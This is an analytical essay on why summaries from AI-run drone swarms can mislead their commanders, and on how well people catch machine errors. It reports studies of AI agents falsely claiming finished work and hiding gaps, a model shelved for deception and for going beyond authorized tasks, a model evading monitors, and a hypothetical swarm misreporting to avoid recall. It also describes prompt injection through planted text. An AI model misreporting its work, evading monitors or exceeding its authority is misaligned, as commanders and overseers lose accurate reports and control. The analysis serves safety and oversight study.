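A commander supervising a hundred drones cannot watch them all and learns about most of them from the system's summary. If something went wrong, the summary might look no different. This could happen for at least eight reasons, only one of which requires the software to have anything like a motive for misleading its commander.

| What shapes the summary | Where there is evidence of it | What causes it |
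|---|---|---|
| The classifier that picks targets also supplies the report | Military systems | Ordinary design |
| Thresholds and rankings | Military systems | A setting |
| Compression | Military systems for lost detail, other AI systems for the wrong answers that follow | Limited bandwidth and attention |
| A language model's wording | Other AI systems only | Ordinary training |
| Training that rewards approval or success | Other AI systems only | A flawed reward |
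| A goal that interruption would defeat | Conjecture | A goal the system pursues |
| Enemy deception | Military systems for decoys, other AI systems for planted patterns and text | The enemy's intention |
| The vendor's design choices | Military systems | Commercial and technical decisions |

Most of the military evidence consists of press reports, because armed forces publish few measurements.

### One classifier with two jobs

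When the swarm's classifier labels a farm lorry as a military truck, the label causes the swarm to send a drone to attack it and also supplies the word "Truck" in the line the commander reads. A commander who checks the decision against that line is comparing the label with itself, so the two will always agree, even when the label is wrong. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, mention friendly-fire incidents in Iraq that began when a decision-support system wrongly detected approaching enemy jets. Operators who checked the same system for confirmation would have seen the same false detection.

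A report should reassure a commander only to the extent that it is likelier to appear when the target is right than when it is wrong. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds of error after the report = odds of error before it × (chance of that report if the target is wrong / chance of that report if the target is right)

In the example mission, six of the 60 nominations are wrong, so the chance of error is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. A report based on the same classifier lists all 60 as valid. Both chances in the brackets are then 100%, so the fraction equals 1 and the chance of error is still 10% after the commander reads the report.

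Now suppose that a source with its own sensors and software checks every nomination. It flags 80% of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 5% of the correct ones. The average result is:

| | Wrong | Correct | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nominations | 6 | 54 | 10% |
| Flagged | 4.8 | 2.7 | 64% |
| Not flagged | 1.2 | 51.3 | 2.3% |

If the check does not flag a target, the chance of error falls from 10% to about 2.3%. The flags also help the commander decide where to look. At two minutes each, 7.5 flagged targets take 15 minutes to examine, while all 60 would take two hours.

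This benefit depends on the check and the classifier making different mistakes. If the second source is a drone with a new model but the same camera, tarpaulins may confuse both models. If the second source flags only 20% of the wrong targets, an unflagged target still has about an 8.6% chance of being wrong, hardly better than before.

A second look by a drone running the same model can do harm if the commander mistakes it for an independent check. Two clean results from independent checks as good as the one above would lower the risk to about 0.5%. If both confirmations came from copies of the classifier, the commander might believe the risk was 0.5% when it was still 10%.

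A human check can also miss nearly all of a system's errors. Amoroso and colleagues discuss software that the Israeli army allegedly used to mark suspected militants in Gaza. According to the magazines +972 and Local Call, about 10% of its markings were errors, and one anonymous source described spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was male. If nearly everyone the software wrongly marked was a man, this check would catch almost none of the errors, and about 10% of approved targets would still be errors.

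### Thresholds and rankings

A threshold determines which objects the commander hears about. If 20 of the 240 objects the swarm did not nominate are enemy vehicles with scores just under the 0.65 threshold, the swarm has missed 20 of 74 enemy vehicles, or 27%. The summary still reads "60 nominated, 60 destroyed", which looks like complete success. A lower threshold would have caught some of the missed vehicles but also put more farm lorries on the list. Somebody has to make that trade-off, but the commander's summary leaves out the missed vehicles.

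The order of the list matters too. Suppose the scores are well calibrated, so that about 72% of targets with a score of 0.72 really are military. Of the 60 nominations, 40 score 0.99 and 20 score 0.72. On average the first group contains 0.4 errors and the second 5.6. The commander has time to examine 20 targets thoroughly and spots any error among them:

- With the highest scores at the top, the commander finds 0.2 errors on average.
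- With the list in random order, the commander finds two.
- With the lowest scores at the top, the commander finds 5.6.

The data are the same in all three cases. A designer might reasonably list the surest targets first because they are the best ones to strike, but that order would direct the commander's attention to the targets that need it least.

Militaries already use software that selects and ranks targets. Yilma Makonnen's *Epistemic Delegation* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) cites reports that systems from the American company Palantir help Ukrainian forces identify targets, retrieve coordinates and present options. Makonnen argues that attention is scarce in war, so a system that makes some signals stand out influences judgment even when people keep the final decision. An anonymous source told +972 that automation had raised the production of targets in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day.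 When a list is that long, the order of the targets can determine which ones anyone examines properly. These accounts are good evidence of selection on a large scale, but they do not measure how often it hides something the commander needed.

### What compression removes

If the display replaces every score above 0.65 with the word "high", the commander can no longer put the 20 doubtful targets first, because all 60 look alike. Fusion software can also hide disagreement between sensors by dropping a dissenting label, as it did for the lorry. This could hide a large difference in risk. If 12 of the 60 tracks contained a dissenting label and five of those 12 were wrong, a target with a dissenting label would have a 42% chance of error, against about 2% for the rest.

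Real military displays already leave out detail. One example is the displays used by the OFFSET commanders, whose team had found live video of little use outdoors. Evidence that missing detail leads to wrong answers comes from other sources.

*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) tested language models that operated a chemistry simulator, whose reports run up to 846,800 characters. In one condition, the models received the whole report. In another, they received a table of contents and could open the parts they wanted. With the table of contents, three GPT models never opened the report in 42–60% of runs and relied on output files they had set up themselves. They computed the correct value about as often as when they received the whole report, but answered with it less often. An orchestrator that works from an index of a hundred drones' logs could similarly fail to report a correct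 value it had computed.

Uncertainty can also be lost without any compression. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. If an orchestrator's language model does this, the commander's display will not show the uncertainty, even with ample bandwidth.

### How a language model words a report

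Language models tend to broaden what they summarise. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they came from. They looked for three kinds of broadening, each of which could occur in a swarm's report:

- The summary drops a quantity. "18 of the 20 vehicles near the bridge were military" becomes "Vehicles near the bridge are military".
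- The summary changes the tense. "Drone 14 saw no civilians at 14:02" becomes "There are no civilians by the treeline".
- The summary turns a finding into advice. "The trucks have stopped beside the farm" becomes "The trucks should be struck at the farm".

The change is hard to notice because nothing in these sentences is invented. The second sentence is the most dangerous for the lorry, because its driver may have come back at 14:05.

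DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models with medical experts who had summarised the same articles for other doctors. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles, and the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad generalisation compared with a plain request for a summary.

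Other results suggest that the bias is avoidable. Summaries by three versions of Claude did not differ significantly from the original texts in how broadly they stated findings. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0, which makes a model's wording vary less, cut the odds of broadening by 76%. All these models are now old. Most of the newer ones in the study did worse than the earlier ones, but that trend may not have continued. Scientific prose also differs from sensor data. A fixed template that prints a label, a score, a position and a time cannot change the tense of a statement. The risk arises when the software composes its own sentences, which vendors of briefing tools advertise that their products do.

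A language model can also summarize every source in the same style. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, says in Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* that this "washes away signals about who the author is". A hesitant note from a tired scout and a label from a drone that has never been wrong might both appear in the summary as calm, fluent statements. Human staff officers rewrite reports too, but they usually know who sent them and may name the sender.

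### Models' accounts of their own work

A commander needs to know what the swarm has done as well as what it has seen. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately AI agents report on their own work. They asked 12 models to review sets of files small enough to read in full, and recorded which files each model opened. They counted a file as covered if at least one line unique to that file reached the model.

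In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the model left at least one file unopened. The final reply was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs, presenting the review as complete in about 53% and not mentioning the gap in about 27%. The share of misleading replies ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Models that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers planted, compared with 32% for models that opened every file.

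The equivalent for a swarm would be reporting "District searched, no civilians found" after the drones had photographed 34 of 40 farmyards. The study counts a claim as false if the reply does not match the record of what the model did, regardless of intention.

In a part of the experiment that closely resembles an orchestrator's role, Smyth and colleagues told six models to hand much of the work to subordinate agents and combine their findings. The models then covered more files, but 83–100% of the reviews that were still incomplete, depending on the model, did not disclose the gap. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledges Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

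At least one company has built a weapon system with this structure. Jacobs describes a California test of the start-up Scout AI's Fury Orchestrator in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*. A model with more than 100 billion parameters planned a mission and delegated it to smaller models on a ground vehicle and several drones, one of which blew up an unarmed truck. No human intervened during the attack. A commander can give Fury orders in ordinary language, according to New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones*. Scout AI expected to need at least another year of development. There seem to be no public measurements of how accurately such a system reports back.

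The rates from the file reviews should not be applied to a swarm. Smyth and colleagues used only five scenarios, made them demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, and designed them mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. Still, models sometimes leave things out of their reports that are much more urgent than an unread file.

In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), a planted file took the place of a software module that the agents' programs needed, and its code ran in 62 trials. The agents mentioned a risk in the text they wrote while working in 46 of these trials (74%), but they mentioned the problem in their final reports in only 13 (21%). Some of those reports denied that the code had run, though the researchers knew from separate logs that it had. In a drone swarm, the working log might similarly contain "position signal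 unreliable, possible jamming" while the commander's summary shows 100 drones on task.

Reports can also be better than the work behind them. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) had agents carry out long data analyses in which the right decision was sometimes not to proceed. Reviewers examined 32 cases in which the agents got such a decision wrong. In 17, the report contained a forbidden conclusion or recommended a disqualified action. In the other 15, it left out the invalid figure or used an acceptable substitute. Overall, the reports relied on invalid evidence in an estimated 47% of these decisions (interval 31% to 61%).

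People who use AI agents in everyday work face the same problem. Among the failures that users described in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 10.3% involved an agent misstating what it had done and 3.2% involved an agent giving a false account of its surroundings. One user found that an agent had reported updating 15 files but had missed one. People mostly write about failures, so these percentages do not measure how often agents misreport.

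A system may report a fact accurately without having acted on it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examined agents that had to find their way past walls to a key, a door and a goal. In all three cases where an agent walked into a wall, the model correctly said that the way was blocked when the researchers asked. The paper explains that answering the question is a separate computation, which may recover information that the original decision did not use. Similarly, when a commander asks a language-model orchestrator why it struck a truck, it generates new text about the decision, which may give a sensible reason that had nothing to do with the strike.

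### What training rewards

Smyth and colleagues suggest that models report work they have not done because training rewards the appearance of completion. Doing a task and reporting it done usually happen together when the task is easy, but a long and tedious task takes much more effort to do and no more effort to claim. If the people or programs that grade the model see only a convincing final report, they may reward the false claim and even mark down a report that admits a gap. Another possibility is that every training task was easy enough to finish, so training never distinguished finishing from claiming to have finished. Smyth and colleagues tested neither explanation, but OpenAI has blamed false claims by its earlier model o3 on graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts.

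An invented example shows how the same thing could happen in a swarm. Developers train an orchestrator in simulation and give it one point for every completed strike. When a target is doubtful, the orchestrator can report either "Truck, high confidence" or "Truck or civilian lorry, drones disagree". The simulated commander vetoes 5% of strikes after the first wording and 40% after the second, so the first earns 0.95 points on average and the second 0.60. Training will therefore favour the first wording, even though nobody asked for misleading reports and the software has no concept of misleading anyone.

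The developers could fix this by deducting ten points for every civilian vehicle hit. If a quarter of the doubtful targets are civilian, each strike then loses 1.5 points on average, and the franker wording loses 0.9 points while the less frank wording loses about 1.4. In a simulation, the developers know which vehicles are civilian. If the system keeps learning from real missions, they need a source for that information other than the system's own classifier, which would score every strike as correct. There is no public evidence that any military orchestrator has learned to word its reports this way.

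AI companies now measure how honestly their models report completed work, and some newer models do better than older ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that a model is harder for people to supervise when it misrepresents its work. On coding tasks that OpenAI chose because they tend to produce dishonest reports, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When the search tool was broken, GPT-5.6 Sol left this out ten times as often. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task.

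Progress has been uneven, though. After o3, OpenAI rewarded models for admitting failure, but the later GPT-5.6 models still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in Smyth and colleagues' test. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in "how it communicates back to the user" about its work.

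The public evidence on GPT-6.1 Astra is thin. The model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but the original report did not name them, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. OpenAI does not yet know the cause. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company plans to investigate and to use training that rewards the right behavior. Nothing connects this model to a weapon, but the case matters to armed forces that buy software built on such models, because a newer version's reports on its own work can be less honest than those of the version they tested.

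### A goal that interruption would defeat

A system might also misreport, even without fear or hostility, because an accurate report would lead the commander to stop it. A swarm with the goal of destroying 60 vehicles will fail if the commander recalls it after 30. If its software chooses actions, including reports, by estimating how many vehicles each will destroy, it will choose the report it expects to lead to the fewest vetoes.

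Planned misreporting would be worse than a habit of misreporting learned in training. A habit tends to produce the same kind of misleading report repeatedly, so testers have a reasonable chance of finding it. A system that plans could report accurately whenever the truth was harmless to its goal and misreport only when a recall was likely, so it might have an excellent record in tests.

To deliberately shape the summary its commander reads, the software must pursue a goal throughout the mission, predict how the commander will react to different reports, and be free to choose what it reports. A classifier that outputs a label and a score meets none of these conditions, but an orchestrator built on a large language model might meet all of them to some degree.

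OpenAI considers deception of users a plausible sign that a model puts finishing its task above other safety considerations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that GPT-6 Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers push it to. No public case exists of a swarm misreporting to avoid a recall, so the idea that a weapon would deceive its commander to finish its task remains a conjecture. At present, a commander worried about false reports has more reason to worry about thresholds.

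A classifier that confuses farm lorries with trucks and a planner that benefits from the confusion would look the same on the commander's screen, but they need different remedies. Training the classifier on more pictures of farm lorries would help with the first problem but do nothing about the second.

### Deception by the enemy

Armies have long used dummy tanks to fool enemy observers. Against a swarm, one good decoy can cause the same error in both the classification and the report, so the summary lists a wooden dummy as a destroyed tank. Decoys also take up the commander's time. If the enemy sets out 60 and the swarm nominates them all, the example mission has 120 nominations, and the commander has 20 seconds for each instead of 40.

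Some tricks fool machines but not people, like the ones that made classifiers mistake school buses for ostriches. Amoroso and colleagues point out that one cannot rule out such errors in military systems. An enemy could look for a pattern that makes its own trucks look civilian or makes a bus look military. A person who saw the picture might recognise the bus immediately, but the summary usually contains only the label. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on many civilian classifiers, but it is much less certain that one would work on a drone's camera in bad light and from a moving aircraft.

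A language model gives an enemy another way to manipulate the system, because the model may treat text it reads as instructions. An enemy could plant a sentence in a radio message or on a sign and hope that the orchestrator follows it or repeats it to the commander as fact. OpenAI reports that the security company Gray Swan tested this kind of attack, known as prompt injection, using 1,810 attacks on coding, browsing and other computer tasks. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra, which is a large improvement, though an enemy at war can make more attempts.

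### The vendor's choices

Somebody at a company chose the default threshold, the colours on the map and the cut-off for the word "high". This is part of a wider pattern in which states rely on private systems to produce, organise and interpret the knowledge behind military decisions, which Makonnen calls "epistemic delegation". He compares it with older worries about contractors, which concerned work such as training troops or guarding bases. A firm that supplies a battlefield picture influences decisions without having to do such work, by filtering the information and making some of it prominent.

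Makonnen distinguishes between seeing the battlefield and seeing how the software produced the picture of it. A platform can give a clearer view of the battlefield while making it harder to see how that view was produced, because the software is proprietary and the operation is secret. An investigator may learn that a swarm nominated the lorry, but not how it weighed one conflicting label against two others. He adds that an army that builds its work around one platform becomes reluctant to restrict it, since restrictions might make the army less effective in the middle of a war.

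The company may not know how its product performs in military use either. An Anthropic official told Washington Technology that the company's main worry was that it had not validated its model for compiling target lists. The company also had no way of knowing how the armed forces were using the model, and learned only afterwards that the model had helped plan the American raid into Venezuela in January 2026. A former senior military official guessed that AI companies had at most one or two people on site to help users. The commander needs someone who combines the military users' knowledge of the mission with the company's knowledge of the model.

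Outside scrutiny is weak as well. Csernatoni (2026), in *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, writes that AI companies keep considerable power to define the risks and the terms of their own scrutiny. For example, OpenAI selected and ran its own tests of the honesty of GPT-6 Astra's reports. It deserves credit for publishing unflattering results, but a defence ministry that relies on them is again trusting a source with a stake in the results.

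None of this requires bad faith. A designer who removes scores from a crowded screen may be responding to complaints from soldiers. But a vendor also has to sell the system, and a display full of question marks looks worse in a demonstration than one with 60 clear red triangles.

### The case for machine reports

Machine reports also have advantages over human ones, the first being the record they leave. Smyth and colleagues could identify false claims because they had a transcript of every file each model opened, and independent file logs exposed the false denials in the module-shadowing study. A scout who reports that a village is empty leaves no comparable record of what they looked at. Makonnen accepts that AI systems may preserve better records than fragmented intelligence work does. After the mission, an army could check the swarm's summary line by line against its logs.

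However, a log that contains only the label "military truck" accurately records the classifier's output but repeats its mistake. Someone also has to read the log, and nobody will do that in the 35 seconds available in the lorry example.

The second advantage is consistency. A tired lieutenant may call a vehicle a truck one time and a tractor the next, while a classifier gives the same image the same score every time. Even the bias that Peters and Chin-Yee found was stable when they repeated their tests, so a buyer could detect it before choosing a model. But consistency also means that if a swarm gets one covered lorry wrong, it will probably get the next 59 wrong too.

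Finally, the people in the chain can be worse than the software because they may fear their superiors or want promotion. One of +972's sources in the Israeli targeting division said "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". That incentive gives a staff officer a reason to approve a doubtful target, which a classifier does not have. But a developer who rewards an orchestrator for completed strikes gives it much the same incentive.

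These advantages are strongest for the simplest reports. A line with a label, a score, a position and a time comes out in the same form on every mission, and testers can count how often it is wrong. A commander would probably find free text from a language model easier to read, but the advantages are much weaker there because the wording varies and an update to the model may change how it writes.

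## Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

A veto protects civilians only if the commander notices when the swarm has picked a wrong target. A commander with automation bias would let the swarm destroy the farm lorry because the screen labels it "Truck". Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than one's own judgment, would lead to the opposite mistake of vetoing strikes on real military trucks.

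There seem to be no published experiments on how well commanders of armed swarms catch misclassified targets. The evidence comes from simpler tasks, air defence, and software that recommends targets for people to approve.

### An experiment in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was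 correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from an algorithm, the rate varied with their background in AI, which the researchers measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background switched 20% of the time, those with a moderate background 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If the same holds for officers, a short introduction to AI could make them trust it more than no introduction would.

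These percentages count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a higher rate does not necessarily mean more mistakes. The participants also did little better than chance in untimed practice rounds, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five, or 53%, when guessing would give 50%. Someone who can only guess loses nothing by following a well-tested adviser, so some of what looks like automation bias may have been sensible. Participants with a perfect practice score changed their answer on the algorithm's advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got every practice round wrong.

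### Experiments with soldiers and cadets

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to check the advice.

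The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these trials, and the public in 9.0%. Those figures include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, as estimated with the paper's statistical model. The cadets had also done better during practice (77% correct, against 52%), but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The researchers suspect that military education and training in AI made the difference, but they can't prove it. Cadets switched more often for extensively tested advisers (8.5% of the time) than for those still in training (4.6%), but it hardly mattered whether the adviser was a human or an AI.

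The paper probably overstates how often people rejected correct AI advice. It reports a rate of about 45% of trials for both groups, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. But that figure seems to include rounds in which a cadet was already right, agreed with the AI and had no reason to switch. The paper counts 516 trials for the cadets, which is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44%, or about 519).

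A larger study of soldiers also found aversion. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

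This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to a machine. But soldiers who are reluctant to approve strikes may still be unable to spot the wrong ones. Suppose two commanders each veto 12 of the 60 nominations in the example mission, six of which are wrong. The first distrusts the software and vetoes at random, which spares 1.2 civilian vehicles on average and loses 10.8 real targets. The second can tell which nominations look doubtful, and spares five civilian vehicles and loses seven real targets. Both approve 80% of strikes, so you couldn't tell from their approval rates which of them can spot errors.

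*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compares decisions made with correct AI labels, incorrect labels and no labels. Australian officer cadets played a gunner protecting a patrol by remote control. In short video clips, a stranger approached and produced either a weapon or a harmless object, and the cadet had to decide whether to shoot. The first round had 54 participants. The second had 27 and used darker, blurred clips, because the researchers suspected that the first set had been too clear for labels to matter.

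The labels made no significant difference in either round. In one series of clear clips, cadets decided correctly 78.6% of the time with a correct label, 78.2% with no label and 75.9% with an incorrect one. The object the stranger carried mattered far more, with the researchers' model giving a 94% chance of a correct decision for a rifle and 32% for an oddly shaped camera. Cadets therefore usually shot the person with the camera, and there was no clear sign that a correct label helped. However, the study had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate effect.

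In two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants identified people as enemies or civilian allies and then received a robot's opinion. The robot's opinions were random, yet they reduced accuracy by about 20%. Participants had some protection because they changed their minds more readily when their first answer had been wrong. They were also less willing to relabel a civilian as an enemy than to relabel an enemy as a civilian.

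That reluctance to harm may be weaker in someone who supervises a swarm. Participants in the experiment had to actively choose to kill, but when a swarm strikes unless somebody vetoes it, the commander can cause a death by doing nothing. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action.

### What a survey or simulator cannot show

No lives were at stake in these experiments. The West Point cadets spent about 12 minutes on the survey and earned a bonus worth 0.1% of their course points. Real stakes might make an officer more careful, but fear and exhaustion could have the opposite effect. Bode (2025) notes in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that people defer more to automated systems under high stress. In a study of undersea threat detection, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and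 metacognition from automatic target cuing*, tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. When participants were alert, automatic cues about possible targets did not help them detect more threats.

The aircraft experiments also asked participants for their own answer before showing them the machine's, which gave them something to compare it with. A commander who reads "Truck, treeline north of road, high confidence" has formed no opinion of the object beforehand and may never see a picture of it. A commander would therefore probably make more errors than the cadets did.

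The share of wrong advice was unrealistic too. About half the advice in the aircraft task was wrong, so a careful participant had plenty of reason to be suspicious. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A commander may be less watchful with a swarm that is right 54 times out of 60 than with an adviser that is right only half the time.

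The West Point study tested only errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice. It couldn't test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system raised no alarm. A commander can make an error of omission whenever the screen looks normal.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed them to the crew. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

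The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had recorded a climbing aircraft sending a civilian transponder code. Crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship and sending a code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The inquiry concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major role. The crew expected an attack and interpreted the aircraft's behaviour as one. They launched the missiles only about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

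Aegis had the right data, but its display made them easy to misread. It showed altitude as a number, so operators had to compare readings over time to tell whether an aircraft was climbing, which is hard to do during a gunfight. Fogarty recommended showing altitude on the ship's large screens, and the Navy started a research programme on decision-making under stress. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families.

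A swarm's display could fail in the same way. Even if the designers had added the conflicting label, "civilian lorry, 0.24", to the screen, a commander who expected enemy trucks might still have overlooked it.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot, an American air-defence system, can engage targets automatically while its crew watches, so it is a closer parallel to on-the-loop supervision. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March the system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew fired on it, killing both airmen. On 2 April another battery mistook a U.S. Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot.

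A British inquiry found several causes of the Tornado's loss. The aircraft's identification transponder was not working, probably because of a power failure. Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery lacked communication links that would have shown it more of the air traffic. Its crew had trained to recognise generic threats but not to identify false alarms.

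The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It criticised the identification equipment, the lack of a shared air picture and the largely automatic operation, in which crews had learned to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control, with changes to software, displays and training. The Army then worked to improve identification and communications and revised its crew training. Horowitz and Kahn likewise describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and continued because units defaulted to the automated settings.

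False alarms were likely to matter because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the system had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile only once in every 10,000 sorties, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would have been false. A crew that had never practised with false alarms would have had no reason to expect so many of them to be false.

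*Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making* cites the Vincennes and Patriot accidents as cases in which people misconstrued information from automated systems. The Vincennes crew needed to believe their system's data, while the Patriot crews needed to doubt theirs, so teaching operators to trust machines more, or less, would have helped in one case and done harm in the other. The crews needed a way to tell whether the data they were seeing could be trusted.

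### Lavender and the review of targets in Gaza

The software that armed forces have used to recommend targets in Gaza and Iran is a decision aid, not an autonomous weapon. A human approves each strike, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the American directive on autonomous weapons does not cover such software. These cases can still show whether people notice when a machine presents a wrong target. A swarm's supervisor also has to notice this, usually with less time.

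The magazines +972 and Local Call reported in 2024 that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One source, who described 20-second reviews, said that human reviewers were often only a "rubber stamp". Amoroso and colleagues quote another source from the targeting division, who compared the work to a factory and said there was no time to look into a target in depth.

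The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they argue that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. Without access to the military's records, outsiders can't determine how long reviewers took or how many errors they caught.

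The disagreement affects what we can learn about supervision from the case. If reviewers had 20 seconds and approved whatever Lavender proposed, human review failed to catch errors. If commanders knew the error rate and accepted it, the reviewers may have been doing what their superiors wanted. In that case, better training for reviewers would do little to change the commanders' decision. Kahn and colleagues make a similar distinction between an operator's automation bias and standing orders to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

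Reviewers may also have had good personal reasons not to object. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an officer who overrules the software can expect to be blamed personally if that turns out badly, while one who approves a bad recommendation can blame the AI. Subordinates also tend to copy superiors who approve targets readily. The Israeli experiment found soldiers wary of AI, but the same soldiers might behave differently in a unit that counts approved targets.

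### Maven and the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that President Trump suggested Iran was responsible, but that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility by late September.

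The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated it from the base and it had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. American databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

Much of what is known about the role of AI comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. They told Bloomberg that the site went into the Maven Smart System with other potential targets and was among those recommended for the first day. Maven, made by Palantir, combines more than 150 data sources and helps staff prepare and coordinate attacks. It had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the officials said the pressure to finalise targets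 quickly contributed to the error.

Some personnel at Central Command, which carried out the strike, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to the officials. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for checking the intelligence fed into Maven for gaps, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the error. After the strike, the company added a function that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence, and a person familiar with the work said the function had already found some.

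If this account is correct, people had classified the site as military years earlier and did not update the record after part of it became a school. Maven passed on the outdated record; it did not itself mistake the school for a barracks. Staff then took the absence of a warning to mean that somebody or something had checked the target. This is an error of omission, which the West Point experiment could not test. In the example mission, a commander would make the same error by assuming that the orchestrator checks each nomination against a register of farms when nobody had built that function.

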